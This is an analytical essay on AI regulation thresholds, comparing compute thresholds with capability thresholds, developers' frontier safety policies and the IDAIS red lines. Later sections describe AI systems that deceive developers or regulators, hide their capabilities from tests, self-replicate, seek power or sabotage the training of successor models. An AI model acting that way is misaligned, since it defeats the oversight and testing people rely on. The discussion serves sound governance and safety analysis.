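Heim and Koessler describe three options but do not recommend a figure. The options are based on the largest models of mid-2024, which used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

A threshold above current models, like the American 10^26, would cover only the next generation, whose abilities would be the hardest to predict. A threshold at the level of current models, like the European 10^25, makes sense if those models already show warning signs, or if governments want to check companies' assurances for themselves. A threshold of 10^24 would leave a wide margin of safety, but many developers would have to test models that later prove harmless.

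On this account, the tenfold gap between the EU and US figures is less arbitrary than it looks, because the EU figure was meant to cover existing models and the US figure future ones. The gap was also smaller than it looks, because the compute used for leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, which amounts to tenfold growth in only 20 months.

Growth on that scale means that regulators have to keep revising any threshold, and it is not obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Better algorithms allow developers to build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include cheaper chips, which bring smaller companies above the threshold, and evidence that the models it covers are safe. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to re-examine the US figure at least every few months, which is demanding for a rule whose main attraction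 is simplicity.

### What the experts thought

Respondents to the expert survey leaned towards using compute thresholds to identify systems that need further scrutiny (M = 0.68). They agreed much more strongly that compute alone should not be used to judge unacceptable risk (M = 1.20), but that statement began "Since training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk", so agreeing with it also meant accepting that reason.

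Average agreement fell to 0.28 on the simpler statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute, and opinions varied more than on any other statement. One explanation is that people who dislike compute thresholds can still accept that, if they exist, they are best used for scrutiny.

Private-sector respondents were more sceptical, averaging -0.17 on the scrutiny statement compared with 0.79 for everyone else. They may have known more about how little one can tell about a model from its compute, or they may have worked for companies that would face the scrutiny. The group's published averages are consistent with as few as 12 respondents, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

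Experts disagreed with having a single compute threshold (M = -0.53) and only weakly supported having at least two tiers (M = 0.24). More respondents chose "I don't know" for these two statements than for any others in the survey.

They were also lukewarm about using scaling laws to inform the thresholds (M = 0.31). Scaling laws are the main reason to use compute at all, but they only predict that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will make smaller errors than a similar one trained with 10^25. They don't predict when a model becomes able to help someone make a weapon, which a regulator needs to know to choose a figure.

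### Dangerous models must rarely fall below the line

A first filter works only if dangerous models rarely fall below its threshold, because nobody has to test the ones that do, however good the later tests are. Flagging a harmless model is a much less serious mistake, since its developer only loses some time and money on tests.

Heim and Koessler accepted that some low-compute models could pose significant risks. They expected other laws to address part of that problem and thought any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual enough for regulators to adjust. Two later papers describe ways a compute threshold could miss a risky model. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model do more computation when people use it, for instance by producing many answers and keeping the best. In its example, a capability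 that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24.

A compute filter could also miss specialised models. ESM3, a model of proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it deserves the stricter classification anyway, and that the European Commission could use its power to designate models individually. The separate American threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, would probably have covered it. The power to designate models makes the filter safer, but someone has to notice the model first, and the filter was meant to spare regulators from examining every small model.

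## The case against compute thresholds and the evidence since 2024

Opponents of compute thresholds argue that capable models will increasingly fall below them, because developers keep finding ways to improve a model without a bigger training run. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay from the month the consultation opened, gives the fullest version of this argument. At the time, Hooker ran Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, which had signed the company commitments at Seoul. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, adds some points about risk but draws heavily on her essay, so the two are not independent support for the argument. Hooker also took part in the consultation, but the essay is not her submission.

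She concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have written them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She adds that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number.

### From compute to capability to risk

Cohere disputes both assumptions behind compute thresholds: that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous.

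Hooker counters the first by pointing to small models that outperform large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test results, the best average score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

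These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they rank models by parameter count rather than training compute. A small model can use more compute than a large one if it is trained on enough text. By the usual formula, training Llama 3.1 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, which has over twenty times as many parameters. So part of the small models' progress came from using more compute. The leaderboard shows that a limit on model size would be a bad threshold, but it is weaker evidence against a limit on compute.

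Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities improve erratically. Regulators also want forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, and small errors grow larger the further ahead a forecast goes.

Inferring a model's risk from its capability ignores its training data, where people use it and how much safety training it has had. Hooker imagines two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. Both would fall in the same class under a compute threshold. Cohere compares this to judging electrical danger by wattage without checking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

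Those who want to use compute only as a first filter can accept this argument, since later tests are supposed to tell the two models apart. But it is a serious objection to using compute alone, which three consultation participants favoured.

### Improving a model without a bigger training run

The filter has more trouble with techniques that raise capability while adding little or nothing to the count.

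Better data is one way to reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Developers can remove duplicates from the training text and prune passages the model learns little from. Training compute is proportional to the amount of text, so a developer who reaches the same performance with half the text also halves the compute. Six consultation participants stressed data quality.

Better designs have a similar effect, but in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and Hooker expects something else to replace it eventually. She doubts that any forecast made before 2012 of how performance grows with compute still held after convolutional networks transformed image recognition that year. A new architecture could likewise make a compute threshold based on transformers irrelevant.

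In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to write training examples for a smaller "student". The student learns from good worked answers instead of raw web pages, so it needs less training to reach a given level of capability. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher while its own training stayed under 10^25 FLOP. The student would then count as a large model only if the rule included the compute used to train the teacher.

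Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one kind of task, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The developer who fine-tunes a model often did not build it, and Hooker expects total compute to become harder to add up as more models change hands between stages.

Finally, a model does computation when someone uses it, which is called inference. It can produce many answers and keep the best, or write out its reasoning step by step before answering. Users can also give it more material, such as search results or whole books. Hooker worries that someone could give a model sensitive biological data this way, supplying information that wasn't in its training data.

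Most AI products also combine several models or connect them to other software. Hooker complains that neither the US order nor the EU's Act explains how to count the training compute of such a system. Adding it all up could push a chain of weak models over the threshold, while counting each model separately could miss what they can do together.

### Gaming a fixed number

Critics often cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. Fourteen consultation participants said that compute thresholds can quickly become outdated. Their reasons, according to the white paper, included Goodhart's law, better optimisation and the inconsistent figures in different bills. In the expert survey, respondents agreed that thresholds of all kinds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law (M = 1.20).

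Hooker finds a loophole in the American rule for biological models. The limit of 10^23 operations applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could keep that data just under half of the total and face the general limit of 10^26, which is a thousand times higher. A model could also escape the lower limit without any intent to avoid it. Galactica-120B, which was trained on scientific material, can work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM, on the other hand, had already used six times the lower limit, but in Hooker's view it did not clearly pose more risk than its predecessors.

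A developer could also stay under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by training with less compute. Because a model's errors fall smoothly as compute grows, cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^24 would barely weaken the model. But a company planning a run at ten times the threshold would have to accept a much weaker model or find a better training method, which it may have wanted anyway.

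### What Hooker would put in its place

Hooker thinks some fixed limits work, and gives blood-alcohol limits for drivers as an example. A given amount of alcohol has about the same effect on drivers every year, whereas a given amount of compute produces a better model each year.

She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10%. Compute could be one of the measures, alongside tests of the particular risks that worry the government, such as help with biological weapons, and some indicator of general quality. Regulators could rank specialised models separately from general ones. The EU already uses a relative threshold for poverty, set at 60% of median income so that it rises with wages.

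A percentile threshold would never go out of date, and it would give new government safety institutes a predictable number of models to learn from. But it would lose the main practical advantage of a compute threshold, that developers know before training whether the rule applies to them. They can't know in advance what rivals will release or how their own model will score on tests. There is also no reason for the share of models that are dangerous to stay at 5 or 10%, yet a percentile threshold would select the same proportion for examination whether a year produced no dangerous models or dozens.

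If governments do keep counting compute, Hooker and Cohere want a standard method that specifies how to count it for both models that combine several "experts" and training spread across several developers.

### How many people agreed

Although 25 of the 45 consultation participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, only four strongly opposed compute thresholds. In a separate count, four participants feared that governments would look less closely at models that use little compute but already cause harm. Cohere similarly thinks companies could end up spending staff time on hypothetical dangers instead of on bias and misinformation.

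Not all the critics worked independently. One participant quoted by Schuett and colleagues warned that a threshold set too high would be "decorative", and the whole comment closely follows a sentence in Hooker's essay. Any participant who had read the essay could have borrowed the wording.

Of the survey's 98 statements, experts disagreed most about the one on defining some thresholds by training compute (M = 0.28). Its standard deviation was 0.97, so a typical answer was about one step from the average on the five-point scale. The standard deviation was only slightly lower, at 0.958, for the next most divisive statement, which was about pausing development when a model crosses a capability threshold.

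Private-sector respondents gave less support than everyone else to using compute to select systems for scrutiny (-0.167 against 0.788), the largest of the five sector differences that Schuett and colleagues highlight. They also gave less support to separate thresholds for open models, whose weights anyone can download (-0.417 against 0.515), and to notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.333). They were less worried that current tests are too limited for setting capability thresholds (0.667 against 1.455). People in industry may trust the tests because they know them better. They may also prefer a method that leaves more of the judgement with companies, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

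### How fast a figure goes out of date

All of this was largely an argument about the future in 2024, and there is now more evidence.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would then take 3.3 × 10^25 in 2024, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2025 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026. The compute needed would start at the American threshold and fall below the European one within three years, although the capability would be no less dangerous.

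Threefold is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found that efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a 2.83-fold increase each year, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, and estimates a roughly 3.5-fold increase each year. This figure includes improvements made after pre-training, which the older estimate left out, but it relies on only two families of models to estimate how much compute contributes.

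*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check, which looks for models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. The individual cases imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

These estimates lead to very different answers for the same example:

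| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 2 times (lowest case in the direct check) | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2.83 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.5 times (from METR's data) | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 10 times (median of the direct check) | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The capability would still take more training compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations only if the compute needed fell at the slowest rate. At the median of the direct check, it would take less compute than Llama 3.1 8B did.

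This saving may not be available to everyone, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the total gain it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training text. Both changes help more at larger scales. Much of the apparent steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from companies training ever larger models, on which the newer methods work best. If so, a developer with a small budget would save less than the table suggests, and the threshold would become outdated more slowly.

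Even so, capabilities spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that open models that run on a personal computer take a year or less to match a leading model's capabilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that compute monitoring therefore has to start broad or keep expanding. It adds that progress could speed up further if AI systems take over some of the research.

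### Reasoning models

In September 2024, while the consultation was still open, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its results improved with more training of this kind and with more computation per question. Hooker had described the second effect two months earlier, but o1 made it central to a leading company's product.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for what this does to compute thresholds. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

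effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP if it did 10,000 times more computation per question. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold, but its performance would match that of a model well above the American one. This estimate counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so four such increases give 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. The 0.7 is a rough midpoint. The research behind it found that ten times more inference is often worth between three and ten times more pre-training, so the equivalent could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

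Ord notes limits to this. Many techniques stop improving beyond a certain amount of computation, though OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are also greatest on tasks that take people a long time and on tasks with answers that can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. Somebody also has to pay for the computation every time, so running a small model at this level for millions of people would be expensive. The cost would be less of an obstacle to someone who needs only a few very good answers.

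Adding inference to the count would put the same model above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Ord writes that the existing rules aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". He suggests a rule that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and also smaller ones, perhaps from 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. He admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Governments had not taken up the idea by September 2026, when *Beyond Training* still described existing compute thresholds as "silent on inference".

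Epoch AI concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on the training that followed. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods allow roughly ten times less pre-training for the same performance. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine could be matched, using the new methods, by one that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and depends on the test.

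Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence written when GPT-4 was still the leading model, rested on the claim that the leading language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". By September 2025 that was no longer true. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was larger but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

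GPT-4.5 is often cited as a failure of scale. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. But tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compared GPT-4.5 with the trend from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and presumably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5 did about as well as its extra pre-training predicted, or better. More compute therefore still appears to improve a model when the method stays the same. But compute has become a poor guide to which of two models is better when their methods differ, and the leading companies have been changing their methods quickly.

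Epoch AI expected this departure to be temporary. Developers could quickly raise spending on the later stages of training while it was a small part of the total, but at that rate it would dominate the budget in not much more than a year. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 came out in September 2026, but checking the prediction would require a figure for how much compute OpenAI used to train it.

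### Which models are above the line?

Such figures are hard to get. In a survey of models released up to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below 10^25 but couldn't confidently rule them out.

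Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and most of those were for models whose developers had published their size and training data. Eight models had no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For these, it inferred that training had passed 10^25 FLOP from how well the models performed and how much hardware their developers owned. The list has no closed models from 2026, which are the ones a regulator would now most want to check.

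Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, above it. Estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by even more. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. tmychow wrote in a post that the model used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, which would make about 2 × 10^26, twice the American threshold.

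Estimating compute from test scores also assumes that compute tracks capability, so the estimates can't be evidence that it does. Epoch AI didn't use this method for reasoning models, because heavy inference raises their scores.

This weakens an advantage some consultation participants claimed for compute thresholds, that outsiders could verify them. The invited experts wanted external verifiability more than any other quality in a threshold (M = 1.56). Anyone can do the arithmetic for an open model such as Llama 3.1, but for most leading models an outsider has to trust the developer. A regulator with the power to demand training records would be in a better position if the records exist, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use.

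Despite these uncertainties, Epoch AI's list gives some support to the first filter. Nearly all the best-known models of 2024 and early 2025 appear on it, including the reasoning models o1 and o3. The 10^25 threshold separated leading models from the rest reasonably well, even though compute was a poor way to rank the leaders. The 10^26 threshold would have missed most of the leading models. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, smaller reasoning models of the kind that Ord's argument concerns, were probably below both thresholds.

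### How supporters could repair the threshold

Heim and Koessler always expected to revise the figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, likewise calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and says governments should be able to replace the metric as well as the figure.

Whether a government should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on what the threshold is for. To monitor a known dangerous capability, it has to lower the threshold as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^25 operations set in 2024 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, and after a few more years it would cover models that people run at home. To spot new dangers when they first appear, the government has to raise the threshold, or it will soon have too many models to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model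 Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 above 10^26 by 2030. Compute thresholds are better suited to early warning, because they no longer help identify which models have a capability once it has spread to small ones.

Another fix is to count all training compute, including the stages after pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed leaving those stages out because they added only about 1% to the total. That advice now looks out of date, since in Epoch AI's illustration of the new methods their share is already about 9% and was growing fast. Counting all training would again cover the models that gain most from reasoning training, but it leaves distillation unresolved. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Including it would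 close the loophole, but it could also give a modest model an enormous total because its developer used a few examples written by a leading model.

Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute" highly promising. This measure adjusts the raw count for better methods, so that 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 would count as 10^26 in 2023 terms if efficiency had tripled each year. It directly addresses the complaint that compute thresholds become outdated, but it loses much of the simplicity that made compute attractive. The regulator would have to choose a rate of improvement, and the estimates above differ so much that two officials could disagree about whether the same training run crossed the threshold.

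Fenwick points out that a developer who distils a model to stay under the EU's 10^25 threshold may gain nothing, because the AI Act also allows classification by "indicators and benchmarks".

A more radical change would be to apply thresholds to companies instead of models. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for the final training runs that count towards thresholds. Its spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the training compute of its flagship model probably fell. A trigger based on the company's total would have covered OpenAI throughout, however it divided its compute between pre-training, refinement and experiments. It would not cover a small firm that fine-tunes or distils someone else's model.

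## The case for thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold applies to any model with a specified dangerous capability, regardless of its size or how it was trained. A compute threshold misses such a model if its developer found a way to train it with less compute than the threshold. Nineteen of the 45 consultation participants suggested capability thresholds, making them the most commonly suggested alternative to compute thresholds.

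### Why test the ability itself

A count of operations can miss changes in what a model can do, as a case from biology shows. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic group that trained a model on genomes. To limit misuse, the group left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. Within a few weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the model on such viruses. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so the two versions would look almost identical to a regulator counting operations. Testing what each version could do with viral genomes might distinguish them, but only if someone tested the fine-tuned version as well as the original.

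Capability thresholds can also be narrow, whereas a compute threshold can't separate a model that designs pathogens from one that improves crops. Pannu and colleagues point out that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society. They want tests to focus on the few abilities that could lead to a pandemic or damage on a similar scale, and they consider even "bioweapons planning" too vague to test for.

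The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls capability thresholds a compromise. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* says capability thresholds track risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. The Forum's members had already chosen them for their own policies, so it was partly defending their practice. But Koessler and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion in 2024.

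A capability is only a proxy for harm. Someone who has learned from a model how to grow a pathogen still needs a laboratory and materials. Also, no one can test a model before it exists, so Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to test.

### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon. The threshold starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. In this threat model, a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, wants to make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and an AI model could supply the expertise they lack.

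The threat determines which capability matters, so a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" such people make or obtain a weapon and use it.

Anthropic writes in the policy that it can't yet give highly specific details about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An earlier version, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes as of May 2025, was more definite. It compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could with the online resources of 2023. The attackers were assumed to have money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

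Finally, Anthropic plans to maintain or strengthen its existing safeguards, which include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights against theft. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither their products nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

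A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Here the attacker is a team that has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide the work. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. The recommended safeguards are stricter because they have to withstand well-funded attackers. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to match the threat more closely, according to the list of changes on its website.

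Most respondents to the expert survey would probably have approved of this structure, since they wanted several tiers of capability thresholds (M = 0.90) and different thresholds for different capabilities (M = 1.06).

### What an uplift study measures

Human uplift studies use the same basic comparison as Anthropic's earlier test. Pannu and colleagues describe them as randomised trials in which people attempt a task with or without access to an AI model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Because assignment is random, a large difference is unlikely to mean that one group was more skilled.

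Suppose 50 people try to complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and five succeed. Another 50 use both the internet and the model, and 15 succeed. The uplift is 20 percentage points. The study measures the uplift, but the developer still has to decide whether it is "significant" in the sense the threshold requires.

In two small early studies, people with access to leading models from mid-2023 were not significantly better at planning biological attacks than people with only a search engine. Experts using GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning, but the differences could have been due to chance. Pannu and colleagues warned against using these results to predict what later models could do.

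The result also depends on what people in the comparison group are allowed to use. In the frameworks of May 2025, Anthropic's baseline was the online resources of 2023, OpenAI's was the tools of 2021, and Amazon's was whatever was publicly available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum explains that with a moving baseline, if freely available tools improve as fast as the models do, each new model can show little uplift even as the absolute danger grows. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes less realistic every year.

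Respondents to the expert survey moderately supported using uplift studies to inform capability thresholds (M = 0.61), but they supported using threat models much more strongly (M = 1.05). One possible reason is that threat models have to come first, since an uplift study can only measure how much a model helps with a task that someone has already identified as dangerous. Respondents also agreed that the lack of agreed threat models makes capability thresholds hard to set (M = 1.06).

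### Do safeguards belong in the definition?

People disagree about whether "capability threshold" means the dangerous ability alone or the ability together with adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of an earlier version, defined "Required Safeguards" separately, as the standards needed once a model had reached a capability threshold. Respondents to the expert survey, however, agreed (M = 1.13) that some thresholds should specify both the concerning capabilities and the safeguards that would be adequate for them.

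The choice of threshold affects what outsiders learn. If a threshold depends only on what a model can do, a developer that has promised to report crossings must report a dangerous model even when it believes its safeguards are good enough. If the threshold also takes safeguards into account, the developer can decide that they are adequate and report nothing. But a company can't decide what to do from a model's abilities alone. The Seoul commitments dealt with this by calling risks intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

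The survey's statements seem to use both meanings. One was that companies should add safeguards if a model exceeds a capability threshold, which fits the first meaning. Another was that companies that can't provide adequate safeguards should pause "until the thresholds are no longer exceeded". Pausing doesn't make a model less capable, so unless the developer removes the ability itself, the second statement makes sense only if better safeguards can bring the model back below the threshold.

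There is a practical reason to keep safeguards out of the definition of a threshold. Respondents agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (M = 1.13), so most thresholds that combine the two would be incomplete.

The other is that companies change their promises about safeguards. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. With separate definitions, a reader can see that a company has relaxed its promises without changing its view of which abilities are dangerous.

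### How similar are the developers' thresholds?

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds of six developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that they were slight variations on the idea that a model becomes dangerous when it significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. The table shows three of the thresholds, using Anthropic's newer wording from July 2026.

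| Developer | Who gets the help | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | People with a basic technical background | Significantly helps them make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it |
| OpenAI (2025, "High" level) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Gives them meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Someone with few resources | Significantly assists with scientific procedures, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties |

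The agreement depends on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which the Frontier Model Forum admits leave room for developers' own judgement. Two companies could adopt the same wording and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, contrasts this vagueness with a UK government standard, under which different observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold.

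Pistillo proposes testing for "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that make up a dangerous ability. Standards bodies would agree on a list for every developer to use. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar list of warning signs for biology, which includes helping someone acquire materials, solve problems with a laboratory procedure, and release a biological weapon. Testing these skills separately makes it easier to see what a model can do, but somebody still has to decide which combination is too dangerous.

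Developers' thresholds differ more outside biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies formal thresholds to three "Tracked Categories", which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic also has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. It has another for misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

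OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. When OpenAI published it, the company had worked out its response to High much more fully. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for not yet specifying what it would do at Critical. That level became a practical concern on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release.

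### Autonomy and automated research

Eleven consultation participants focused on autonomy, or how much a system can do without people. Some recommended looking for particular abilities, such as replicating without human help or manipulating people as well as an expert could.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had no formal threshold for autonomous replication or persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and long-range autonomy among its "Research Categories", areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through other policies that include restrictions on political campaigning.

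Anthropic's autonomy threshold for misaligned systems depends on both what a system can do and how it is deployed. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and the system has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. The concern is that such a system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

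Five participants suggested thresholds based on economic impact, such as the value AI adds by automating research and development. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes close to this idea.

One threshold in the company's policy is reached when its models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

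The other is for AI progress to reach double its previous rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times more compute each year and also make their methods three times more efficient:

normal progress in one year = 3 × 3 = 9 times

two years of progress in one year = 9 × 9 = 81 times

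The answer is 81 rather than 18 because each year's gains multiply those of the year before. This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

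The two statements are compatible, because the July policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. But this threshold has moved far from the original idea. Nobody can check it by testing one model, since it depends on a forecast of how fast a company will improve the next ones. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had not always noticed such accelerations immediately. An economic or research-based threshold may describe the danger well but still be hard to apply on time.

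### Red lines

Three consultation participants proposed a red line for self-replication. Unlike every threshold described so far, a red line does not allow a company to keep a dangerous model, no matter how good its safeguards are.

The most prominent list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. At Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues summarise:

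- *Autonomous replication or improvement.* A system should not be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- *Power seeking.* No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- *Weapons.* No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
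- *Cyberattacks.* No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- *Deception.* No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The last one protects the rest, because a test is of little use if the model can hide what it is able to do.

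Not all five are red lines in the strict sense. The one on power seeking prohibits actions, so a system that could seek power but didn't would not cross it. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave the same room for judgement as the companies' thresholds. The line on weapons is stricter than Anthropic's policy if it refers to what a model could do without its safeguards, because Anthropic would keep a model with that ability and try to stop dangerous users from using it. If it refers to the help that people can actually get, the two positions are much closer.

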